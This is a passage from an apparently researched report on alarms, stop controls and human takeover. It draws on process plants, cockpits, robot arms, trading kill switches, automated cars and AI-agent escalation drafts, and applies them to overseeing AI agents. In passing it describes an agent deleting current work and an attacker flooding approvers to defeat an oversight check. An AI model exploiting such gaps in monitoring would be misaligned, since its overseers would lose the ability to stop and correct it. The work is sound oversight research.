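A standing alarm is one that stays on because the condition behind it persists. These figures are at least 15 years old and apparently come from Matrikon, a software vendor. They are also slightly inconsistent. Two thousand alarms a day in a power station is about 14 every ten minutes, but the same source lists an average of eight. Still, the lowest daily average in the table is more than eight times the recommendation, and rough data can't explain a gap that large. Hills's 2016 undergraduate dissertation also gives some independent support for the lopsided priorities. In alarm data from two companies, it found that the share of high-priority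 alarms averaged five to six times the standard's limit.

A few badly configured alarms can produce most of a plant's alarm activity. In one petrochemical plant that the Energy Institute describes, nine alarms accounted for 85% of all alarm activity, and one of them went off 921 times in a week. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15%. This cut the average rate by 26%, but the plant had started at one alarm a minute, so it still had about seven every ten minutes.

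Accidents prompted much of this guidance. After the 1994 explosion and fires at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, the UK's Health and Safety Executive recommended limiting alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor. It also said that the ultimate safety of a plant should not depend on an operator's response to a control-system alarm. A report it commissioned concluded in 1998 that alarm problems like the refinery's were widespread in industry.

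The exact numbers look more like committee judgement. The IChemE Safety Centre explains the target of one alarm every ten minutes by assuming that an operator needs ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and watch the reading recover. If every alarm took that long, the operator would have no slack, like the five operators in the earlier example whose queue kept growing. The target works only if the typical alarm takes much less than ten minutes.

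The numbers also apply to large plants with central control rooms, and the IChemE Safety Centre advises other industries to calibrate them. For the company with 1,009 alarms a day from its AI agents, meeting the target would require seven operators on duty around the clock. The earlier calculation, based on five minutes per alarm, gave a minimum of four.

### Alert levels in the cockpit

Pilots have less time than plant operators, and the rule for their alerts concentrates on urgency instead of counting alarms. The FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), which the US Federal Aviation Administration applies to airliners and other large aircraft, divides alerts into three levels:

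| Level | Pilots must become aware | Pilots must respond | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red |
| Caution | Immediately | Later | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | Yes, with no urgency specified | Possibly later | Any except red or green |

Warnings and cautions must reach the flight crew through at least two senses, such as a light with a sound or a vibrating control, because a pilot looking out of the window may miss a light and one listening to air traffic control may miss a chime. Alerts must also be understandable when several go off together, and each must disappear once the condition that triggered it ends.

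The rule also requires that the crew be able to silence false alarms that interfere with flying when the alerting system fails. The control must be placed so that a pilot won't operate it by accident or out of habit, and the cockpit must show clearly that the alert is off. Process plants have a similar feature called shelving, which lets an operator temporarily hide a nuisance alarm. A safeguard such as a time limit can bring the alarm back if the operator forgets. If engineers can mute an AI agent's monitor, it needs one of these safeguards.

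The text took effect in January 2011 and doesn't define "immediately" in seconds. It replaced a 1977 rule that prescribed coloured lights. The FAA justified the change by citing advances in technology since then, and considered integrated sights, sounds, vibrations and messages more effective than lights alone. Experiments can test that claim, but the division into three levels is more of a convention. After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress made an alerting system with these three levels a condition for certifying new airliners.

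### Stopping a robot arm

Machine builders use two standards to decide what a stop command should do: ISO 13850 on emergency stops and IEC 60204-1 on the electrical equipment of machines. IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three ways of stopping, which are easiest to see in a factory robot swinging a windscreen towards a car.

In a category 0 stop, the machine cuts power to its motors at once. The arm may coast until its brakes stop it, and a gripper that needs power to hold on may drop the glass. In a category 1 stop, the motors use their power to slow the arm under control, and the machine cuts the power once the arm is still. In a category 2 stop, the arm slows down in the same way but the power stays on, so the motors can hold the arm in position and it can resume quickly.

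An emergency stop must be category 0, which cuts power immediately, or category 1, which brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts power. Category 2 is not allowed because it leaves the motor powered, so the motor can still move, and the fault that caused the emergency may be in the controls holding it still. Designers choose between categories 0 and 1 by assessing the risks. Category 0 removes the source of motion sooner, but category 1 may stop a heavy arm in a shorter distance.

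ISO 13850 sets requirements for the emergency stop button. The button must work at all times, override the machine's other functions and need only one action from a person. It is red, and any background behind it is yellow. Releasing the button must not restart the machine; restarting takes a separate, deliberate command. The standard also treats the emergency stop as a backup to guards and other protection rather than a replacement for them.

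The categories carry over well to software, even though it has no momentum. Pausing the file agent while it keeps its password is like a category 2 stop. Revoking the password instantly is like category 0 and could leave a folder half-moved. Letting the agent finish moving the current folder and then revoking its password is like category 1. By the logic of the machinery standards, a pause would be acceptable for an ordinary interruption, but an emergency stop would have to end with the agent's password revoked.

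These categories are based mostly on engineering reasoning. Anyone can work out what a raised robot arm will do when its motors lose power, without an experiment on operators. Under the standards, the designer decides the acceptable stopping time, because it depends on how fast the arm moves and how close people can get to it.

### Five seconds for trading alerts

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets a time limit for alerts at firms that let algorithms place orders on financial exchanges. Their monitoring systems must generate an alert within five seconds of the triggering event. The firms must then act "as soon as possible", which may mean an orderly withdrawal from the market.

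The five seconds cover only detection, the first of the seven links in the chain. The regulation sets no limit in seconds for a trader to notice the alert, understand it and act. An algorithm that sends 200 faulty orders a second (an invented figure) would send 1,000 before the alert has to appear. Alerts therefore can't be the main protection, and the regulation also requires automatic checks that block orders before they go out if their price, value or volume is outside set limits. Another control counts how often a strategy has repeated itself and, after a preset number, disables the system, which stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

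The regulation requires a stop control, called kill functionality, that lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the markets where it trades. To cancel orders selectively, the firm has to know which algorithm and which trader or client is behind each one. The kill function cannot undo completed trades, so the firm also needs a plan for the shares it is left holding. It must be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions, which is the market equivalent of reaching a safe state.

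Several of the less famous clauses deal with people:

- The trader in charge of an algorithm must monitor it in real time, and so must a risk-control function that does not report to the trader.
- Compliance staff must be able to reach whoever controls the kill function at all times, unless they have direct access to it themselves.
- The firm must periodically test its contact procedures, including those for outside trading hours, so that staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency.
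- Once a year, the firm must check that its controls can withstand twice the highest message volume of the previous six months.

A test of contact procedures might have exposed the weaknesses behind the engineering firm's bad Friday.

The European Commission based the regulation on a draft by the EU's markets authority, which had held public consultations and analysed costs and benefits. Runaway algorithms, such as Knight Capital's in 2012, had given regulators reason to act. According to a recital in the sister regulation for trading venues, alerts must come as close to instantly as technically possible and "therefore within no more than five seconds". The five-second limit doesn't follow from that reasoning, because computers can raise an alert in a fraction of a second. It looks like a compromise about what firms could reasonably build rather than a measurement of how quickly traders need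 to know.

### Handing a car back to its driver

Car regulators have set time limits for the driver as well as the automated system. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorway-type roads while the driver does something else. According to the United Nations, it dates from 24 June 2020 and entered into force on 22 January 2021. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) later published an amended version, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). It raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022).

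When the system reaches something it cannot handle, it issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand. It also suspends whatever the driver was watching on the car's built-in displays. If the driver does not respond, the system must escalate the demand within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. It must normally wait at least ten seconds after the demand starts before beginning this manoeuvre, but it may begin at once if there is a severe failure.

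The ten seconds are a minimum, to give the driver time to take over, whereas the trading rule's five seconds are a maximum for the machine. In ten seconds, a car travels about 170 metres at 60 km/h, the original speed limit for these systems, and about 360 metres at 130 km/h. The system therefore has to detect a planned event, such as a motorway exit, well in advance. Researchers have measured takeover times in simulators, but regulators still have to use their judgement to set a single limit for every driver and situation.

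A fully driverless car has no human driver to take over. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first international rules for such cars, a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists changes to the fallback requirements among the final edits to the UN Regulation, which is number 185. For the Global Technical Regulation, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a proposal that relies on a safety case, a documented argument with evidence that the system can drive safely. The manufacturer has to support the safety case with simulations and with tests on tracks and public roads, and keep monitoring the vehicles after launch.

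This approach lets a manufacturer choose a response time that suits its vehicle but requires it to defend the choice. It is also harder for outsiders to check than a fixed time of ten seconds. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international motoring federation (FIA), describes the rules as the start of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

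California has focused on helping outsiders reach the company behind a driverless car. Under Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 law whose requirements took effect on 1 July 2026, each car must have a two-way voice link that lets emergency officials nearby talk to a remote human operator, and the company must keep a dedicated telephone line for those officials. If officials declare an area off limits, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. The state Department of Motor Vehicles' 2026 rules also require companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds.

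These requirements are meant to shorten the eighth delay in the chain, the time an outsider spends working out whom to call. They arose from firefighters' complaints that driverless cars were blocking their work. Even when an operator answers within the 30-second limit, the car may take longer to move. The limit is also hardest to meet when a quick answer matters most. The seven operators in the earlier example would nearly always meet it on an ordinary day, but hardly ever during a long period of tripled demand.

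### Stop buttons for high-risk AI and weapons

The EU's AI Act covers much more than any of these rules, and its wording is correspondingly loose. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state, using a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

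Article 14 does not set a time limit for any of this. A single limit would be difficult to write because the article covers both software that ranks job applicants, where a day may be soon enough, and software that helps run a power grid. Without a limit, two providers could offer very different stop buttons and both claim to comply. The article also applies only to high-risk uses, so it would probably not cover an agent that tidies drawings on a company's server.

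The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how they are used, such as in recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

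The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023, sets its policy on autonomous weapons. It requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The directive also includes something close to a timeout default. If a weapon can't complete its engagement within the time and area its commander and operator intended, it must end the engagement or ask the operator for further input.

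That leaves the number to whoever plans the mission, which is sensible because the equipment ranges from missile defences to slow drones. Like Article 14, the directive is a policy judgement about what people should be able to control, and neither includes a test of whether a tired operator can use the control in time.

### Drafts for software agents

In 2026, several engineers proposed more detailed rules for AI agents through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Their proposals are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit. A draft expires after six months, and the IETF tells readers to cite it only as work in progress. The two drafts described here are individual proposals with no official standing.

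*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a separate controller that stops an agent when the agent needs a human decision. The agent cannot opt out. While waiting, it may read information but not change anything. The controller contacts a list of people in order, who can approve the action, approve it with constraints, give an approval that involves a payment, redirect the agent, terminate its task or defer the decision. If nobody answers within a set time, the controller applies a default that the organisation chose beforehand. The draft bans automatic approval as the default for high-value actions.

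The proposal also includes a check that is meant to show when a person has stopped reading the requests. In an invented example, a purchasing agent sends 47 confirmation requests in 90 minutes, about five times the process industry's target rate for alarms. After the 40th approval, the controller detects that the approver's time per decision has dropped from 45 seconds to under three. It blocks further approvals and imposes a 30-minute rest.

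This makes clever use of data the system already has, but a compulsory rest leaves the agent without its usual supervisor, so Sato requires a second person on the list. He also foresees that an attacker could flood an approver with trivial requests to trigger the rest at a chosen moment. If more than 40% of the recent requests behind the apparent fatigue came from a single agent session, the controller must raise a suspected-attack alert instead of enforcing the rest.

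Another clause prohibits anyone who delivers a request from summarising it, and the controller may not leave out a required field because it seems irrelevant to the decision. This protects the operator from an agent that hides bad news, but it conflicts with the lessons from process plants. Someone who has just woken up could receive a long form, whereas the IChemE Safety Centre wants an alarm system to direct the operator to the cause "with as little noise as possible". A short message with the full record one tap away might satisfy both aims, as long as the controller writes the short message itself.

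A second draft concerns agents that manage telecommunications networks. In *Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks*, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that no standardised protocols currently exist for suspending an agent's task or returning a system to its last safe state. Existing methods mostly belong to individual software frameworks, so a stop command that works on one vendor's agent may not work on another's.

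Wu and colleagues are more sceptical than Sato about asking people. They consider it usually impractical to escalate to a human every time, because the agents do so much so quickly. They prefer to involve people at the end of a stage of work, when a person can review a complete plan and a risk assessment and make one specific decision. That would reduce interruptions, but it would not help when an agent goes wrong in the middle of a stage. Their document only states the problem, and they have deferred choosing a protocol until they agree on the requirements.

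### Which rules set a deadline

Few of these rules put a number on both sides of the exchange between machine and operator:

| Rule | Time limit for the alarm | Time limit for the reply or action |
|---|---|---|
| Process-plant standards | None in common | Depends on the alarm |
| US cockpit alerts | "Timely" | "Immediate" for a warning |
| ISO 13850 and IEC 60204-1 | Not covered | Depends on the machine |
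| EU algorithmic trading | 5 seconds | "As soon as possible" |
| UN Regulation 157 | Escalation within 4 seconds | Usually at least 10 seconds before the car begins to stop itself |
| California driverless cars | Not covered | 30 seconds to answer officials, 2 minutes to redirect cars |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | None | None |
| US Directive 3000.09 | None | Depends on the mission |
| Sato's draft | No official standing | No official standing |

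None of the rules in force here sets a time limit for general-purpose software agents. An agent that trades shares on a European exchange must meet the five-second rule, but only because it trades. If the same agent deleted a company's files, no law would set a deadline for telling anyone.

A single response time for all agents would probably be a mistake. A reply within five minutes would have been soon enough for the engineering firm, which had 40 minutes, but too late for the developer whose agent finished its deletions in 103 seconds. The process industry's method is more promising because it works backwards from the harm to set an allowable response time for each alarm. Under that method, anyone deploying an agent would have to write down how long a person has to respond to each kind of failure, and block the action automatically where that time is too short for anyone to respond.

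## Experiments on noticing and believing alarms

Setting an allowable response time for an alarm assumes that the operator will notice and believe it. The threshold calculation represented both with one unknown, r, the probability that the operator acts on a true alarm. Psychologists have measured parts of r for decades, mostly by giving volunteers a demanding computer task and an alarm that is sometimes wrong.

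### The cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is a slower or weaker response to an alarm after earlier ones have proved false. In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied it as a change in fear. He warned volunteers that they would get an electric shock, cancelled the warning and then renewed it. The second warning frightened them less. Because people who are less afraid may still act, alarm researchers went on to measure behavior.

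In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) interrupted 138 students with alarms while they worked on other tasks. He set the share of true alarms at 25%, 50% or 75% and also varied how urgent the alarms were. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% responded to all of them or none. Urgency and the difficulty of the other task changed the response rate only modestly. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) published the same result in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*.

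Probability matching, which means answering alarms at the same rate as they are true, is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, a person who answers all of them is right 75% of the time, while one who answers a random 75% is right only 62.5% of the time. If 25% are true, a person who matches that rate misses three-quarters of the real emergencies.

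It would also undermine the earlier case for sending doubtful alarms, which put the cutoff at about 0.1% for an operator who always responds. If she matches instead, her response rate r equals the share of alarms that are true, and with the same costs that share must reach about 3% before the alarms are worth sending. Only 0.94% of alarms from the agent company's monitor are true, well below that cutoff. However, Bliss observed matching when 25% of alarms were true, and operators may not behave the same way when true alarms are far rarer.

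Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on the alarm's reliability. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) describes a 1995 study by Getty and colleagues in which people responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true but much more slowly when only 25% were. Driving studies are less consistent. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored sound cues whether the cues' reliability was high or low. The paper also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often despite different false-alarm rates.

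### Are false alarms worse than misses?

The best threshold also depends on whether false alarms or misses harm the operator's work more. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked 32 students to keep a drifting ball on target with a joystick while watching a gauge. The students had to press a key whenever the reading left a permitted range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, and the range changed every 30 seconds.

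The students worked in four groups. One had no help, and another had a spoken alarm that was always right. The third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

| Alarm | Ability to tell failures from normal readings (d′) | Average response time, all failures (seconds) | Average response time, true alarms only (seconds) |
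|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 | n/a |
| Always right | 3.20 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Prone to false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 | 1.69 |
| Prone to misses | 2.61 | 0.88 | 0.37 |

The students whose alarm sounded falsely did worse than those with no alarm. They still agreed with 93% of true alarms, so disbelief mostly made them respond more slowly, probably because they checked the gauge before pressing the key. They also wrongly agreed with 35% of the false alarms.

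Students whose alarm gave false alarms steered the ball worse than those with the perfect alarm even before anything had gone wrong, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. Their alarm never missed, so in theory they could have ignored the gauge until it sounded. False alarms therefore damaged reliance as well as compliance. The miss-prone alarm damaged only reliance, since students still responded at once when it sounded. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may lower a person's opinion of the whole system because a false alarm is obvious as soon as it happens, whereas a miss may go unseen.

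Each group had about eight students, so the exact figures are uncertain, and the difference in steering between the two faulty alarms was not statistically significant. *Dual-Task Performance* found partly contrary results. Its student pilots watched for conflicting traffic while doing a tracking task that resembled flying. They complied less as false alerts became more common, but their tracking improved. So false alarms probably damage belief in the alarm more, but whether they do more harm overall depends on the work.

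### Air traffic controllers and conflict alerts

Air traffic controllers receive an alert when two aircraft seem likely to pass too close, and many of these alerts are false. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 alerts at five facilities. They checked whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed course, how long that took, and whether the aircraft came too close.

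Overall, 47% of the alerts were false, close to the share in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, where 32 of the 72 alarms in the false-alarm group (44%) were false. Yet controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to miss them, and aircraft there did not lose their required separation more often. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the cry-wolf effect appeared to be absent.

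The most likely explanation is that controllers do not depend on the alert. They watch the same aircraft on their screens, and Wickens and colleagues found that they often acted before the alert sounded. A controller who has followed two aircraft for several minutes can judge an alert almost immediately. The students could also check their gauge, but only by looking away from the joystick and doing some arithmetic.

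The false alerts may also be easier to forgive. A nuisance alert works as designed but gives the operator no useful information, for example because the controller has already planned a turn that the software doesn't account for. A controller who understands why such an alert went off has little reason to think the system is broken. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in en-route centres were nuisances, based on how long alerts lasted and whether and when controllers responded.

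This was an observational study, and a comparison of five facilities could easily miss a moderate effect. It also provides little evidence about systems that are nearly always wrong. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from West African upper airspace over 11 months and judged 313 of them false. The researchers warn that when false conflict alerts share a sound with other alarms, controllers may start to disregard those alarms too.

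The engineer at the firm is more like the students than the controllers because she has not been watching the agent. When the page arrives at 2:00 a.m., she has to find out what the agent was doing before she can judge the page.

### Failing to hear an alarm

Some operators ignore an alarm because they doubt it, but others never notice it. Inattentional deafness is the failure to notice an audible sound while concentrating on something else. Dehais and colleagues (2014), in *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit*, tested for this with 28 general aviation pilots in a flight simulator. Each pilot made two landings, one of which included wind shear, a sudden change in wind that can be fatal near the ground. An alarm sounded during both.

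All 28 pilots noticed the alarm in the calm landing. In the landing with wind shear, 11 of them neither reported it nor reacted appropriately. The pilots who had already heard the alarm in the calm landing did better, and only three of them missed it later. Practice with the actual sound seems to help, although the second landing came soon after the first and a real emergency may come years after training.

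A louder alarm may not solve this, because the pilots could hear the sound when they weren't busy. Using another sense is more promising. *Comparing the Effects of Visual-Auditory and Visual-Tactile Feedback on User Performance* (Burke et al., 2006) combined the results of 43 studies and found that adding sound or touch to a visual display made people faster and improved their performance scores, but did not reduce their error rates. Sound helped most with one task and a normal workload, while touch helped most with several tasks or a heavy workload.

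These results give some support to the US cockpit rule that warnings must reach pilots through two senses, but the support is indirect because many of the studies tested ordinary feedback rather than alarms. The results also suggest that an on-call operator's phone should vibrate as well as ring, though they do not show whether either would wake a sleeping operator.

### What a spoken alert can leave out

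Spoken alerts take time to hear, and each has to wait for the previous one to finish. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) tested whether an assistant could save time by leaving out what the listener already knew. In their preregistered study, 114 people recruited online monitored four delivery drones in a simulation called DroneWorld. The screen showed 24 numbers, six for each drone, including its battery level, altitude and distance. The numbers changed every 2.25 seconds, and participants had to click any that crossed a danger threshold, with no colours or flashing to mark them.

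Each participant completed 20 scenes of about 17 seconds, with three or four problems in each. A briefing before each scene named some of the problems to come. In half of the scenes it covered about three-quarters of them, and in the other half less than a third.

For 56 of the participants, the assistant named every problem in full, such as "drone 3, battery low", in the order they began. When too little time remained for another full alert, it beeped. The other 58 had a selective assistant, which chose which problems to mention, when and how fully, using a model of what the briefing had told the listener. If the briefing had mentioned drone 3's battery, the assistant might say only "battery low". Full alerts averaged 2.8 seconds and shortened ones 1.7.

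| | Assistant that named problems in full | Selective assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Problems caught, all scenes | 78.5% | 85.8% |
| Problems caught after a thin briefing | 74.5% | 86.0% |
| Problems caught after a fuller briefing | 82.4% | 85.7% |
| Problems missing from the briefing that the assistant announced | 38.3% | 94.1% |
| Late problems that the assistant announced | 0% | 83.2% |
| Late problems caught | 47.3% | 89.5% |
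| Scenes in which participants rated the assistant helpful | 83.8% | 92.9% |

The odds of catching a problem were 1.73 times as high with the selective assistant (95% confidence interval about 1.2 to 2.5), after adjusting for differences between people and scenes. After thin briefings, people also caught problems about half a second sooner (0.45 standard deviations). After fuller briefings, neither the 3.3-point gain in problems caught nor the gain in speed was statistically significant. Das and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that the people who knew most would benefit most.

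People understood the shortened alerts well. Their first click after one was correct 92.7% of the time, compared with 29.0% for someone who relied on the words alone. By the end of the scene, they had found a problem the alert referred to in 95.3% of cases, against 97.9% for fully worded alerts from the same assistant. After the alert ended, they took 620 milliseconds longer to click correctly than with a fully worded one (0.86 standard deviations), because they had to work out the missing part. But the shortened alerts took less time to say, so people still clicked correctly 520 milliseconds sooner, measured from the start of the alert (0.71 standard deviations).

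The selective assistant did not help people remember the scene more accurately, which would matter at a shift handover. People did not report significantly more mental effort or frustration with it. They agreed more strongly that it had told them what they needed to know, but that difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions asked.

The experiment doesn't establish that shorter alerts work better, because the selective assistant also chose different problems and announced them in a different order. Das and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these effects. Their list of alerts suggests that selection mattered more than brevity. In the scenes with thin briefings, where most of the benefit occurred, 17 of the selective assistant's 23 spoken alerts named the problem in full. An assistant that used only full alerts but started with the unexpected problems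 might have done nearly as well.

The assistant also had an unusual advantage, because the experimenters had written the briefings and knew what each participant had read. A real monitor would have to guess what an operator knows, and the study did not test the effect of wrong guesses. "Deletions above limit, server 2" is a shortened alert sent to someone who has had no briefing, and the selective assistant would probably have written it out in full.

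### Alarms that come with evidence

The controllers' results suggest that false alarms do less damage when the operator can check them. Manzey and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 256 participants, who handled a quality-control alarm alongside other work. Between 10% and 90% of the alarms were true, depending on the group.

In the first experiment, participants could not check the alarms. When half or fewer of the alarms were true, most people left a significant number unanswered. In the second, participants could check the underlying data, though this took time away from another task, and the cry-wolf effect shrank dramatically. The third made checking more laborious, but the benefit remained. The fourth added another task, and the extra workload affected the result. An alarm that shows its evidence may therefore help least during an alarm flood, when the operator has the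 least time to look.

For the file agent, the evidence could be a list of the deleted drawings and when each was last opened. The engineer could see within seconds that the agent was deleting current work. This would shorten the understanding link, which took six minutes on the good night, and give her a reason to believe the next page.

An AI model could write an explanation instead, but the explanation could be wrong. Si and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 online workers to check factual claims with either a search engine or a language model's explanations. Workers with explanations were faster than those with search and about as accurate overall, but they trusted the explanations too much when the model was wrong. They were not under the time pressure of an alarm, though a person in a hurry seems unlikely to be more sceptical. It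 would be safer to show the list of files alongside any explanation.

### Graded and grouped alarms

A likelihood alarm tells the operator how probable the danger is. The agent company could set a threshold above which half of the alarms are true, then use red alarms for sessions above it and amber alarms for the rest. There would be about 10 red alarms a day and about 1,000 amber ones. Operators could answer every red alarm immediately. Only 0.4% of the amber alarms would be true, so operators might learn to ignore them entirely, but they would still include four of the day's ten dangerous sessions.

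*Likelihood Alarm Displays* (Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, 1988) tested graded alarms with people who were steering a target while judging whether sets of four numbers contained a signal. The alarms used colours or synthetic speech to indicate how likely a signal was. The grading helped people divide their attention between the tasks and did not necessarily add to their mental load. However, *Dual-Task Performance* found no benefit from three alert levels over two. Graded alarms seem worth trying, but there is little reason to expect that adding more levels will keep helping.

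Grouping combines several alarms with a common cause or type into one message. DroneWorld provides some accidental evidence on this, since a shortened alert such as "battery low" could apply to more than one drone. When an alert covered two problems, participants caught both 70% of the time. When it covered three, they caught an average of 2.18 from a message of less than two seconds, whereas three full alerts would have taken more than eight. But that average is only 73% of the problems, compared with 97% of those that had their own full alert. A grouped alarm should therefore list everything it covers, so that the operator does not stop after fixing the first item.

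### Rare dangers and expected alarms

Nearly all of these experiments present emergencies at a rate that would be unacceptable in a workplace. Dixon and colleagues gave students one failure a minute on average, and DroneWorld produced a problem about every five seconds. Participants also knew alarms were coming, because responding to them was part of the task.

Such an experiment is hard to make realistic. About one in 106 alarms that the agent company's operators see is true. Dixon and colleagues gave each participant 40 true alarms. Doing the same at the company's rate would take about 4,250 alarms, or 35 hours of 30-second trials. The lowest share of true alarms that Manzey and colleagues tested was 10%, roughly ten times the company's.

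Rarity probably makes people worse at noticing real problems. When targets are rare, people searching for them miss a larger share, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an attempt to counteract this effect in three groups. One group raised more false alarms than the others, but the groups did not differ significantly in their ability to tell targets from non-targets. Telling operators to be more vigilant may therefore make them more willing to report a problem without making them better at recognising one.

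The experiments may also overstate how often people disbelieve alarms, because a student who ignores one loses a small bonus at most, while a controller who does so may cause a collision. They are therefore better for comparing two designs, such as an alarm with evidence and one without, than for predicting how many real alarms an operator will miss. They also leave out what was hardest for the engineer that night, since every participant was awake and at the screen when the alarm sounded.

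## Experiments on taking back control

Even when the engineer is awake, believes the page and has her laptop open, she still has to work out what the agent has done, choose a command and make sure it works. In most of the alarm experiments, one key press or click counted as a correct response. Taking over from an automated system is harder, because the person has to join a task that has been running without them.

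### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automating a process can make the remaining human work harder. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator with the rest, including most emergencies. The paper is mainly about process plants, with some examples from cockpits.

An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of watching a computer do the job, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one. An operator who has lost this skill will also struggle to tell whether a wrong-looking reading comes from a fault in the plant or from misjudging the last adjustment.

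The operator also lacks an up-to-date understanding of the process. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process, whereas someone summoned by an alarm has to act quickly on very little information.

Asking the operator to watch more closely does not solve this. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. Making operators write down the readings does not solve it either, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic controls can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can.

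Her remedies depend on how fast the failure develops. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. A failure that develops in seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. In slower failures, operators can gain time with a response they have practised until it needs little thought. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get so little practice at work.

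### The out-of-the-loop problem

Researchers call this difficulty in taking over the out-of-the-loop problem. Part of the problem is that people lose situation awareness, meaning they no longer fully notice or understand what is going on. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions, and then made the program fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure.

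People who had kept more control lost much less awareness. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the loss most likely happened because people went from actively working on the problem to passively receiving the computer's answers. This fits the results from air traffic control, where controllers who were already following the aircraft coped well with false alerts. The experiment supports only part of Bainbridge's argument, because skills that fade over years are hard to study in a laboratory.

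A designer can leave people some control at several points. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* divides a control task into monitoring displays, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. Its simulations, with 30 people, varied which of these jobs the person and the computer did, and included several automation failures. The engineering firm's file agent does all four jobs alone. The firm could have it propose a list of folders and let the engineer choose. This would take up some of the time the agent was supposed to save, but she would know something about the work before anything went wrong.

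### How long drivers take

The largest body of evidence on handing back control comes from studies of partly automated cars. Takeover time is usually the interval between a takeover request, or a visible hazard, and the driver's first braking or steering. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, with 4,556 participants in total. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds.

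The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds describes the spread of 520 averages from different experimental conditions, not of individual drivers' times. Those averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry.

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which isolates the effect of each one:

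| Condition | Change in average takeover time (seconds) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 | Statistically significant |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 | Statistically significant |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 | Five studies or fewer |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 | Five studies or fewer |
| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a film | +0.29 | Statistically significant |
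| Driver could anticipate the request | −0.54 | Five studies or fewer |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 | Statistically significant |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 | Five studies or fewer |

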